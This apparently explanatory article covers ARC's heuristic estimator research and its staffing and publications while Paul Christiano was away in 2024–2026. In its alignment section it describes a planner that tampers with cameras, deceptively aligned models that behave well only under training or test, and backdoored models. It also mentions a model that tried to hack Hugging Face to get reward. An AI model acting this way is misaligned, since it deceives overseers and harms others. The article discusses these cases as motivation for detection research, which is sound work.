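# The Alignment Research Center's heuristic estimator programme after Paul Christiano's departure in 2024

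## Heuristic estimators and the Center's plan up to April 2024

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. In its main research programme, ARC tries to predict how a neural network will behave by reasoning from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than by the usual method of running it on many examples. ARC calls the algorithms for doing this heuristic estimators, and general versions of them are still hypothetical.

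Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021 and led it until April 2024, when he left for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated advanced AI models. Jacob Hilton then led the organisation until Christiano returned as executive director in the summer of 2026. The programme was closely tied to Christiano's ideas, which raises the question of whether it stalled without him. He kept co-authoring ARC papers while he was away, and ARC's work since his return can't be counted as work done without him. The answer also depends on what the programme had in April 2024, which was an idea from mathematics, a plan for using it on neural networks, and a lot of unfinished work.

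### What a heuristic estimator does

Mathematicians can often give a likely answer to a question they cannot settle by proof. The standard example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but a probability estimate suggests there are. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$. That gives roughly $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs below $N$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases.

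Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) named the middle step of this argument in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Under this presumption, one treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out how they are related, and so takes the average of their product to be the product of their averages. They did not claim to have discovered the rule, which the mathematician Terence Tao had stated in nearly the same form in 2012 and number theorists had relied on long before that. But nobody had a formal version, a set of rules a computer could apply.

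Guesses of this kind can be revised. If $x$ is an odd prime then $x + 2$ is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This and the other known corrections raise the twin prime estimate by about 30%. Other revisions overturn the guess completely. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but this is wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

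A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that would keep track of all this. It takes a formal expression $Y$ that defines some number, and a set of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$, each of which describes some structure in $Y$. It returns a best guess at the value of $Y$ based only on those arguments, which ARC now writes as $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m)$. (The 2022 paper uses a different symbol for $\mathbb{G}$, and ARC's later writing often calls the arguments "explanations" or "advice".) With no arguments, the estimator must still return a default guess. It does not look for arguments itself, just as a proof checker does not look for proofs.

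The Alignment Research Center's 2024 post *Research update* gives a small example, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Someone who has computed nothing should guess 4.5 for each digit, and so 90 for the sum. If they learn that the sixth decimal digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, they should revise their estimate to 90.5. Once they know all twenty digits, they should give the exact sum.

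A fuller example of the presumption of independence is a random logical formula with 20 true-or-false variables and 40 clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation, so a clause fails only when all three literals are false. The task is to estimate how many of the $2^{20}$ (a little over a million) assignments of true and false satisfy every clause. Each clause holds on 7/8 of the assignments. Given no arguments, the estimator presumes the 40 clauses are independent and multiplies their fractions, which gives $(7/8)^{40}$ of the assignments, or about 5,020.

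Now someone supplies the argument that one clause contains the variable $x$ and another contains its negation. The first can fail only when $x$ is false and the second only when $x$ is true, so they never fail together. The chance that both hold is therefore $1 - 1/8 - 1/8 = 3/4$, rather than the $(7/8)^2 = 49/64$ calculated by assuming independence. The estimator replaces $49/64$ with $3/4$, and the estimate falls to about 4,920. If the two clauses had shared $x$ with the same sign, and no other variable, their failures would have tended to coincide and the estimate would have risen to about 5,125. Forty clauses have 120 places for literals, so each of the 20 variables appears six times on average and there are many such overlaps to point out.

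Combining the arguments is the difficult part. The estimator can combine facts about two separate pairs of clauses by multiplying. It is harder to estimate how often A, B and C all hold from how A relates to B, B to C and A to C. Christiano and colleagues thought that extending the presumption of independence coherently to cases like this was the largest obstacle to a formal theory of heuristic argument. No such theory exists, although there is one for proof.

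### How it differs from a proof and from sampling

A heuristic estimate is much easier to produce than a proof because it only has to account for the correlations noticed so far, whereas a proof has to rule out every hidden correlation that could invalidate the result. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even without the valid proof that a proof checker needs to reach a conclusion. Unlike a proof, which settles its question permanently, the estimate may change when the estimator receives a new argument.

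The other alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws assignments at random, checks each one, and reports the fraction that satisfies the formula. This works very well for 20 variables. But with 200 variables and 400 clauses, the presumption of independence gives an estimate of about $6 \times 10^{-24}$ for the satisfying fraction, and no feasible number of random draws would include a satisfying assignment. The estimate still takes one line of arithmetic. So the first advantage a heuristic estimator might have over sampling is in estimating the probabilities of very rare events.

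The second is harder to define. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on each of a thousand random inputs. Christiano and colleagues concede that this is far more convincing evidence than any heuristic estimate, since it leaves little room to have overlooked something. But it does not show *why* the circuit outputs 1. A circuit deliberately scrambled to hide its workings could pass the same test. A short proof would have to find the structure responsible, and Christiano and colleagues hoped that a good heuristic argument would do so too, though without the certainty of a proof.

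The 2022 paper's definition does not guarantee this, because sampling also takes in an expression and returns a guess, and so counts as a heuristic estimator. The paper was meant to cover a narrower class, which it called deductive estimators and ARC later called mechanistic. These work forward from the definition of a computation to its behaviour, rather than inferring its behaviour on unseen cases from seen ones. ARC could not define this class formally. Banning randomness would not exclude sampling, because a sampler that draws its inputs from a fixed, random-looking list is deterministic and still explains nothing. The hope that heuristic estimators will provide explanations therefore rests on a distinction that ARC can illustrate but not state exactly.

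Working forward from the definition doesn't guarantee a good answer either, because the estimate depends on which arguments somebody has found. Wu's thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), based largely on his time as a visiting researcher at ARC, estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids. Treating the 27 constraints (nine rows, nine columns, nine boxes) as independent gives an estimate of about 0.00003 grids. Starting from grids in which every box is already correct, and presuming independence only for the rows and columns, raises it to about 15,000. The true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$. The second estimate is still too low by a factor of more than $10^{17}$ because rows and columns constrain one another in ways that it ignores.

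### What the 2022 paper set out to do

Christiano and colleagues presented their paper as the statement of a problem. They listed six properties that any reasonable estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up: the estimate of $aX + bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate of $Y$.
- If somebody can prove that $X$ is at least zero, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ at or above zero, whatever else the estimator has seen.
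- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think $X$ and $Y$ related, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of the two estimates.

The Center's researchers could state the fourth and sixth properties only informally. Each of the six looks reasonable on its own, but the researchers knew of no estimator that had them all. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, failed the requirement about proofs because it could give a negative estimate for the average of a square.

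The list deliberately omits the natural requirement that more arguments should always improve the estimate. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with no reason to expect either value. The sensible guess for their sum is 0. If somebody then proves that $A$ is $+1$, the sensible guess becomes 1. But if $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the sum is $-1$, and a valid argument has made the estimate worse. This will sometimes happen by chance, but a person who picks arguments in order to mislead can make it happen reliably. That is a weakness in a tool meant for checking AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

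Beyond the six properties, the authors wanted an estimator that reflects the arguments mathematicians find convincing, even when it is also given spurious ones. More precisely, if there is a good informal argument that $X$ is about $\mu$, there should be a formal version $\pi$ of it such that every set of arguments containing $\pi$ yields an estimate close to $\mu$, however misleading the other arguments are. An algorithm could pass any fixed list of such tests by having the answers built in, so they planned to keep a large private collection of test cases.

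The paper also proposed starting with a simple case, Boolean circuits, which compute a 0 or a 1 by chaining together operations such as AND and OR. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. In the paper's three-input example, presuming that every gate is independent gives an estimate of 30/64. The correct answer is 16/64, and the estimate is wrong because it ignores an input that two of the gates share.

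### Why ARC wanted this for alignment

Nearly all of that is about primes and circuits. Jenner (2022), who had no part in the work, remarked in a summary, *ARC paper*, that it was not explicitly about AI alignment. The motive for the work, which goes back to ARC's beginnings, is explained only in a short appendix.

Before he founded ARC, Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. He announced the new organisation in April 2021 as a nonprofit for research on intent alignment, as Christiano (2021), in *Announcing the alignment research center*, put it, which means training models so that they are trying to be helpful and honest. It was tiny. The notice Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!*, from early 2022, lists two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and a very large aim: alignment methods that would go on working however far developers scaled up machine learning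 and however the resulting models worked inside. (ARC also started a project to evaluate AI models, ARC Evals, which became the separate organisation METR.)

ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), set out the problem that led to heuristic estimators. It describes a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. The model contains information about the tampering, because it needs that information to predict the footage. The problem is to get the model to report it. Training the model on questions whose answers people can check is not enough, because a model that reports the facts and one that reports what a viewer of the footage would believe give the same answers to all of those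 questions.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a prize competition for outsiders, assessed 30 proposals from 25 people, and paid out 70,000 dollars for proposals from eight of them. It later dropped most of the approaches in its own report. The one it kept was to tell the two situations apart by the mechanism behind the model's prediction. The model predicts a smiling face in both, but in one case because a person will be smiling in the room and in the other because somebody will have interfered with the camera. This approach requires a formal account of why a network produces the output it does.

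Two established fields, interpretability and formal verification, have similar aims. Interpretability researchers try to understand a network's internals well enough to describe them to other people, but large networks may not work in ways that people can understand. Formal verification seeks mathematical proofs about a network, which ARC considers out of reach for interesting behaviour in large models. A heuristic argument is supposed to be less demanding than either, because only a computer has to be able to follow it and it does not have to be certain.

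The Alignment Research Center describes three intended uses. The first, mechanistic anomaly detection, flags an input on which a model does well for an unusual internal reason. It starts from a set of arguments $\Pi$ that explains why the model's average loss (a measure of how badly it is doing) is low on the training inputs, meaning that an estimator given only $\Pi$ predicts a low average. When the loss on a new input is also low, the estimator predicts the loss on that input from $\Pi$ alone. If the prediction is low, the same arguments explain the new case. If it is high, the model has done well for some reason that played no part in training, and the input deserves a closer look. In the camera story, arguments about people in a room would explain the happy faces in training but would give no reason to expect one on a camera that somebody has covered with a photograph.

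Low probability estimation is meant for disasters too rare to show up in testing. Wu notes that a test on $n$ random inputs reveals almost nothing about behaviour much rarer than one in $n$. A model in wide use may process far more inputs than anyone could test beforehand. A second network returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Given arguments that explain how both networks work, the estimator estimates the average of the second network's output over all inputs, which is the probability of a catastrophe. The estimator could also assess a single output from a record of the model's internal computation, which would help if the second network were too slow to run every time.

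Safe distillation involves a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one, trained on the same task and giving similar answers on the training inputs. Heuristic arguments explain why the two agree. On an unfamiliar input, the estimator uses these arguments and the fast model's internal computation to predict the slow model's answer without running the slow model. The prediction matches the fast model's answer if the reason for the agreement still applies; otherwise the two may differ. The trusted model makes this problem easier than anomaly detection, and the result is more useful because the user gets a substitute answer rather than only a warning.

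A worry called deceptive alignment motivates the first two uses in particular. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it is being trained, and would behave differently elsewhere. Tests of behaviour are a poor defence, since such a model would behave well under test too. Its internal reasons for behaving well would still differ from those of an honest model, and a heuristic argument is supposed to capture those reasons. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* compares the case to a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input.

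ARC described its accounts of the three uses as sketches, which seems right. Each begins with "suppose that we find a set of arguments", but finding those arguments for a real network is most of the problem. Each also assumes the estimator that ARC had failed to find in its 2022 paper.

### Way of working, and what was unfinished

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on theory first and judges ideas by their worst case. It says it is dissatisfied with any method if it can tell a plausible story of how the method would eventually fail, which lets it reject most methods without building them. ARC acknowledges that it may therefore miss methods that work because real networks have some helpful structure that the worst case lacks. This approach also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the programme has survived, because a group can make progress for years largely by ruling out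 ideas, and that is hard to distinguish from being stuck.

By April 2024 nobody at ARC had found the general estimator. Eric Neyman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, devoted a chapter of his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, to the search in March 2024, a few weeks before Christiano left, and described it as still under way. His chapter suggests that the core problem was not Christiano's alone. Through 2023 ARC had also been trying out another property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, but had not found a satisfactory way to state it.

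The overview that ARC published some months after the departure gives a fuller list of gaps. ARC could measure the quality of an explanation only informally, so an algorithm that searches for explanations had no proper target. Explaining everything a model does would probably be too hard, so the search would have to concentrate on potentially catastrophic behaviour without choosing arguments in a way that biases the estimate. ARC also did not know whether explanations always exist, and the plan would not cover a behaviour that had none. It therefore needed what it calls the no-coincidence principle, which *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states as the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. Some weights may also have no explanation of the right kind, because training simply tuned them to match an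 average in the data. ARC's example is the number of pawns a queen is worth in chess. The rules of the game fix that number, but it is not obvious that there is any reason for it short of playing out a great many games.

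## Leadership, staff, hiring and funding from 2024 to 2026

ARC had few people to do that unfinished work. When it opened a hiring round in June 2023, its theory team had three permanent members: Christiano, who led it, Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton. At most three temporary researchers had recently been working alongside them, according to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. The team lost its leader when Christiano left in April 2024 and, if nobody else had joined by then, had two permanent members left.

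### Christiano's departure and return

On 16 April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). His job was to test models, particularly for capabilities that matter to national security, which is very different from ARC's research. He stayed on when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and says he was technical lead at both.

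It is less clear when Hilton formally took over. By October 2024 he was writing ARC's overview of its whole research plan. *Jacob Hilton*, a December 2025 profile from MATS, lists him as researcher and executive director. (MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors.) He could have become executive director at any point in the twenty months between Christiano's appointment and that profile. He had been on ARC's permanent staff since at least June 2023. Before that he worked at OpenAI on interpretability and on training models from human feedback, and his doctorate was in set theory.

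Christiano was executive director again by 22 July 2026, when his personal website listed him in that role, after an absence of about 27 months. He explained his return in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), a post that was public by 4 August. The post mentions a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, so Christiano probably finished the post in the two weeks after that.

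Hilton stayed on as vice president of research when Christiano returned, but Christiano wrote that his own main focus for the next six months would be ARC's research agenda. From late July 2026, therefore, ARC's work under Hilton's direction can no longer be separated from its work under Christiano's.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that he also works one day a week at CAISI as a special government employee and will continue to advise AI developers. On 9 September he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026) that he had joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its committee overseeing safety and security. The OpenAI Foundation added that he would be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. In November he gave three public lectures on the risk of an AI takeover. Rob Wiblin, who introduced them in *One of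 AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), still called leading ARC Christiano's "primary role".

### Who worked there

ARC's permanent research staff grew by about one person at a time. There were two in early 2022 and three in mid-2023. The Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)*, a job notice that was up in 2025, gives four permanent team members, again with at most three temporary ones. On 20 September 2026 the Alignment Research Center listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. (Wilson Wu is a different person from Gabriel Wu, whose thesis contains the Sudoku estimate.)

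Excluding Christiano, ARC had two permanent researchers in 2023 and four in both 2025 and September 2026, assuming that the notice did not count him while he worked for the government. That group therefore grew by only two people around the time he was away, and his return accounts for all of the increase since then.

David Matolcsi had left ARC by 3 May 2025, when *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) described him as a former ARC researcher. He had just published three posts on what he saw as the obstacles to ARC's plan, and Hilton recommended them to readers of ARC's blog. Xu's departure is harder to date. He published a long post on estimating the risk of rare failures in September 2024, but *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), the November 2025 post that set out ARC's new research goal, does not list him among its six authors. By September 2026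 he was no longer on the staff list. Neyman, that post's lead author, was also off the list by then. George Robinson, another of its authors, was not on the list either, though he may never have been.

The arrivals are better documented. Wilson Wu had worked on other approaches to interpretability, including short proofs about networks. Winer is a physicist who, in December 2025, was still a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with an official affiliation to ARC; nine months later he was on the full-time list. Lecomte has a doctorate from Stanford, where he worked on computational complexity, and had already co-authored an ARC paper in 2024.

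These changes were a large turnover for such a small group. Of the three permanent researchers of June 2023, only Hilton seems to have been there throughout. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote the 2022 paper that started the programme, and by September 2026 only Christiano, who had left and returned, was at ARC. *Competing with sampling* had six authors, four of whom were still on the staff ten months later. But most of the people who had spent longest on the original problem had left, and the staff lists don't show why. They may have lost faith in the approach, had a better offer, or wanted a change.

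Outsiders have found it difficult to track the programme's staff. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, gives a range of one to ten full-time researchers, and its list of names includes Xu but not Hilton. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a volunteer-edited reference page, still described Christiano as one of ARC's researchers at the end of 2024, eight months after he joined the government.

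ARC had five full-time researchers, though one of them spent a day a week in government and had just joined the OpenAI board. It also had one person in operations, Harshita Khera. Its board consisted of Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin. There is no sign in this list that ARC was a large organisation awaiting Christiano's return, or that it had declined without him.

### Hiring

ARC paused hiring in January 2024, before Christiano left, and said it expected to reopen applications in the second half of the year. It had started its 2023 hiring round because its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and it wanted people trained in those fields even if they had never worked on alignment. Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematical and computing puzzles, had a short phone call and then spent a day at the office. ARC kept applications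 open until at least the end of August.

ARC paused hiring three months before Raimondo's announcement and gave no reason. It may already have known that Christiano might leave, but small organisations often pause hiring once they have filled their positions. The pause is therefore poor evidence that his departure damaged recruitment.

ARC paused hiring again in April 2025, so it must have resumed before then. It told applicants to expect a reopening around August and had not updated the notice by October. By then it wanted both theorists and researchers with some experience of machine learning experiments, though it was still working out how to interview the second group.

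The second pause came soon after ARC had begun to change its research goal. In June 2026, Winer (2026) wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the technical agenda had developed a great deal over "the past 15 months or so", which dates the change to about March 2025. Reconsidering what to work on may have given ARC a reason to pause hiring, but ARC did not give this as its reason, and the timing may be a coincidence. ARC was recruiting again by 18 November 2025, when Neyman and colleagues invited applications in the same post that set out the new goal.

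ARC usually hired people through trial visits. In 2023 it offered visits of one to three months and expected to ask about half of the visitors to stay. By 2025 it expected to ask between a third and a half. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account from December 2025, gives ten weeks as the typical length. Hiring this way is slow, but it suits a field in which hardly anyone has relevant experience when they join. Several people contributed to ARC's work as visitors but never joined its permanent staff.

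The visitor, who has a background in statistical physics, came for only two weeks, at Winer's invitation. He compared ARC to an academic computer science group, with projects, regular meetings to resolve obstacles, and talks and papers at the end. ARC gave him small research problems that suited his training, and he spent much of the day arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. His account is probably favourable, since he was a guest with a friend on the staff, but it describes a working research group a year and a half after its founder left.

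ARC's job notices suggest that the work had also become less dependent on supervision. In 2023 researchers mostly worked alone and checked in with a research adviser, perhaps twice a week. The 2025 notice does not mention an adviser, and says that a typical researcher spends about a quarter of the time working with others. Both notices are advertisements, so they are weak evidence, but the later one describes a group whose members can direct one another, as ARC needed after Christiano moved to another job.

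When Christiano returned, he advertised in *Returning to ARC* for an automation lead, an engineer who would build tools so that AI systems could do more of ARC's technical work, and who would secure access to models and computing power. ARC's researchers were already using AI heavily. Christiano also wanted a chief of staff to handle nearly everything except research direction, including hiring, fundraising and communication. He planned another hiring round for researchers within a few months and expected ARC to grow rapidly.

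Seven weeks later the staff list had neither an automation lead nor a chief of staff, which is unsurprising so soon. In late November the Alignment Research Center was offering visiting positions year-round. On its hiring page, it also invited engineers interested in automation to get in touch, but said it had no definite timetable for hiring any. That wording may be older than Christiano's post.

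ARC was also recruiting through MATS. In August 2026 MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* listed all five of ARC's researchers as mentors. They wanted trainees who might join full-time by September 2027. Most of the projects were theoretical. Five researchers can't supervise many trainees, particularly if each trainee meets a mentor for one to three hours a week. But ARC was planning for new staff more than a year ahead, which suggests it didn't expect to close.

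If the automation works, headcount will become a worse measure of how much ARC can do. Five researchers who can hand much of their programming and algebra to AI systems may get more done than ten could in 2023. Headcount is already a doubtful way to compare ARC's capacity in 2026 with its capacity in 2023.

### Funding

Much less is public about ARC's funding. By July 2022 it had received over 260,000 dollars from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* describes Open Philanthropy as the main funder. It adds that ARC returned a grant of 1.25 million dollars from the FTX Foundation, the charity attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, on ethical grounds after the exchange collapsed.

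Both figures predate this period. It is unclear how much ARC has received since, or whether any of it came from the Alignment Project, through which the UK AI Security Institute funds outside research.

Salaries give a rough idea of how much money ARC needed. In both 2023 and 2025 it advertised pay of $150,000 to $400,000 a year for most people. Four researchers at those salaries would cost between $600,000 and $1.6 million a year, before rent, computing or visitors. The $260,000 would have paid four people at the bottom of the range for about five months, so ARC must have had much more money than the published grants account for.

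ARC paid for the programme during Christiano's absence with new funding or with savings from before he left. Only new grants would show that funders judged ARC worth supporting without him. The advertised pay did not fall after he left, which suggests that ARC was not severely short of money but doesn't show where the money came from.

### Who wrote the papers and posts

Authorship is a more direct test of how much the work depended on Christiano. The table lists the main papers and research posts since 2022. Besides those already mentioned, it includes a post by Hilton on how to score an explanation, and papers on hidden backdoors in models and on estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models. It also includes Neyman's post proposing a precise version of the no-coincidence principle, and three pieces of work from 2026.

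| Date | Work | Authors or credited contributors | Christiano named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* | Christiano, Neyman, Xu | Yes |
| June 2024 | Post on scoring explanations | Hilton | No |
| September 2024 | Paper on backdoors | Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Xu | Yes |
| September 2024 | Post on the risk of rare failures | Xu | No |
| October 2024 | Paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* | Christiano, Hilton, Lincoln, Neyman, Xu | Yes |
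| October 2024 | Paper on low probability estimation | Gabriel Wu, Hilton | No |
| October 2024 | Post, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* | Hilton | No |
| February 2025 | Post on the no-coincidence principle | Neyman | No |
| November 2025 | Post by Neyman and colleagues | Neyman, Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Winer, Hilton, Robinson | No |
| Between November 2025 and June 2026 | Post by Hilton on work with visitors and collaborators | Credits Chen, Robinson, Matolcsi, Stavrianos, Li and Sklar, among others | No |
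| First half of 2026 | Post on joint work | Credits Wilson Wu, Robinson, Winer, Lecomte and Christiano | Yes |
| May 2026 | Paper on mechanistic estimation | Christiano is a joint senior author | Yes |
| June 2026 | Post by Winer | Winer | No |

Twelve of these works, four papers and eight posts, appeared after April 2024 and before Christiano's return. He is an author of three of the papers but is credited on only one of the posts.

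However, Christiano could have done his share of the two 2024 papers before he went to Washington, so they don't show that he was still working on the programme after he left. They appeared five and six months after his departure, and theoretical papers often take longer than that to write up. ARC had already been working on the October paper's central idea in 2023.

That explanation does not work for 2026. The post on joint work credits Christiano alongside Wilson Wu, Robinson and Winer, none of whom appears in the table before November 2025. He is also a joint senior author of the May 2026 paper, which normally means having guided the research rather than just contributing an old idea. He was evidently involved in ARC's technical work again, or still, while the government employed him. How much time he spent on it is unknown. Even an occasional conversation can change a theoretical project,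 so his authorship is compatible with anything from a weekend's help to steady supervision.

ARC's 2022 paper and both 2024 papers that include Christiano list their authors alphabetically, as is common in mathematics, so his name coming first doesn't show how much he contributed.

The posts written without Christiano are the better evidence that other people could set the direction. Hilton alone wrote the October 2024 overview. The November 2025 post, which has six authors, changed the programme's aim and said that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since the lead author first interned there in 2022. Winer's June 2026 post describes the whole plan again, explicitly from his own point of view. Christiano may have discussed all of this with them beforehand, but they could explain and revise the programme under their own names, and people merely carrying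 out his instructions would have found that hard.

Christiano had also stopped writing many of ARC's public posts before he left. The *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers often publish, lists seven posts that he wrote or co-wrote between July 2021 and June 2023, and none from then to the end of 2025. Readers compile the list, and it omits some of ARC's work, so the exact count means little. But the gap starts ten months before his government appointment, so later posts by other people may not all be a consequence of his leaving.

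ARC's blog was also quiet in the middle of Christiano's absence. Between the posts of February and November 2025, it lists only Hilton's introduction to Matolcsi's criticisms. The November post describes that year as unusually productive, though at the time the gap might well have suggested that the programme was running down. ARC published five more posts by the following June. The blog went quiet again after Christiano's return, and on 12 November 2026 its newest item was still Winer's, from 9 June. ARC's handful of researchers publish only when they have something to report, and gaps of several months occurred under both leaders.

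## Formal papers on how a heuristic estimator should behave

In the year after Christiano left, ARC published three pieces of formal theory: a paper on backdoors in September 2024, the paper on iterated expectations that October, and a conjecture about mathematical coincidences in February 2025. According to footnotes in both papers, Christiano did his share of the work before April 2024, and ARC wrote that most of the work in the October paper dated from 2023. The papers are therefore weak evidence that the research continued after he left, and the conjecture matters more as evidence.

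### Errors an estimator should not be able to predict

The properties that ARC listed in 2022 did not constrain estimators enough. Two of them had held up: the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and estimates should respect proofs. Neyman's thesis describes an algorithm for Boolean circuits that has both properties. It writes down every constraint that they place on its estimates and then solves for numbers that satisfy them all. But its estimates change when someone supplies an argument that contains no information, and a sensible reasoner's estimates would not. ARC needed at least one additional precise property to rule out estimators like this.

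*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, which the researchers call the principle of unpredictable errors. The principle comes from ideal reasoning with probabilities. Someone who expects to raise an estimate after reading a report should raise it now, so their best guess at their future estimate must equal their present one.

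In the earlier example of the twenty square-root digits, the estimate starts at 90 and ends at the true value, 78. This drop of 12 does not violate the principle, because nothing known at the start gave any reason to expect it. An estimator would violate the principle if it returned 90 for the sum but 85 for "the estimate I will give once I have seen the digits".

The researchers tried two ways of making this exact. The simpler one, iterated estimation, takes a set of arguments $\Pi$ and a smaller set $\Pi'$ contained in it, and requires

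$$\mathbb{G}(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi') = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

The inner $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ is the algorithm's estimate of $Y$ given all the arguments. The outer $\mathbb{G}$ predicts that estimate from only the smaller set, and the equation requires the prediction to equal the current estimate of $Y$ based on that same set. For example, once the estimator has the digit of $\sqrt{101}$, its prediction of its estimate after also receiving the digit of $\sqrt{102}$ must be 90.5, even though the second digit, a 4, will return the estimate to 90.

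The other version, error orthogonality, brings in a second quantity $X$. For any sets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ contained in $\Pi$, it requires

$$\mathbb{G}\big((Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)) \cdot \mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi_1) \,\big|\, \Pi_2\big) = 0.$$

The first factor is the error in the estimate of $Y$. The second is an estimate of $X$ from arguments that the estimator already had when it estimated $Y$. If the expected product were not zero, the estimator could improve its estimate of $Y$ by adding some multiple of its estimate of $X$. It would therefore have failed to use information it already had.

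The expected product need not be zero if $\Pi_1$ does not lie inside $\Pi$. Let $X$ be the digit of $\sqrt{101}$, and suppose that the estimate of $Y$ is the default 90 but the estimate of $X$ uses the computed digit. A high digit then suggests that 90 is too low, and a low digit that it is too high. Before the digit is revealed, the expected product is 8.25, the variance of a random digit. The estimator is not at fault, because it produced the 90 without seeing the digit. If $\Pi$ includes the digit, the estimate of $Y$ takes it into account and the expected product is zero.

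Both equations were of little help in finding an estimator, although they look like reasonable requirements. One problem is that an algorithm could cheat at iterated estimation by checking whether the quantity it is estimating has the form $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ and, if so, returning $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi')$. The researchers wanted the equation to follow from how the estimator treats expressions in general. They did not know whether the trick would still work for an estimator that also had to respect proofs.

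The equations are also hard to use. To find an unknown algorithm, it helps to have properties that determine its outputs on simple inputs. But even the simplest of these equations requires the algorithm to estimate its own output, so the input contains the algorithm's code, which nobody has written yet.

### Accuracy, and a small example

The researchers therefore replaced the outer $\mathbb{G}$ with an ordinary average. They fixed a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over expressions $Y$, took some easily computed quantity $X$ as a predictor, and called the estimator $X$-accurate if

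$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi))\,X\big] = 0.$$

The errors then have no correlation with $X$ across the whole family of expressions, so no multiple of $X$ can improve the estimates on average. Nothing in this definition asks the estimator about itself. (In this setting an argument is a small program that the estimator runs on each $Y$.)

Suppose an estimator is given expressions of the form $2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and it ignores the first term and returns $3c_2$. If $c_1 = 0.7$ and $c_2 = -5$, the true value is $-13.6$ and the estimate is $-15$, which is too low by 1.4. If $c_1$ is $-0.7$ instead, the estimate is too high by 1.4. The errors cancel on average, so the estimator has the right mean, which the researchers call being 1-accurate. But the error (the true value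 minus the estimate) is always $2c_1$, so its product with $c_1$ is $2c_1^2$. That averages 2 rather than 0, so the estimator is not $c_1$-accurate. Adding $2c_1$ to the estimate makes it exact.

The same estimator is self-accurate, meaning that its errors are uncorrelated with its estimates. An estimator that returned $6c_2$ would not be self-accurate, because its errors would tend to have the opposite sign to its estimates. Halving every estimate would improve it.

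Accuracy also seemed to offer a way of combining arguments, a problem ARC had been unable to solve in 2022. If several arguments each yield an estimate, linear regression finds the weighted sum of those estimates with the lowest mean squared error. Adding a multiple of any one estimate cannot reduce the error further, so the sum is accurate with respect to all of them and is also self-accurate. It remained unclear whether anyone could compute the weights.

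### Two cases that went wrong

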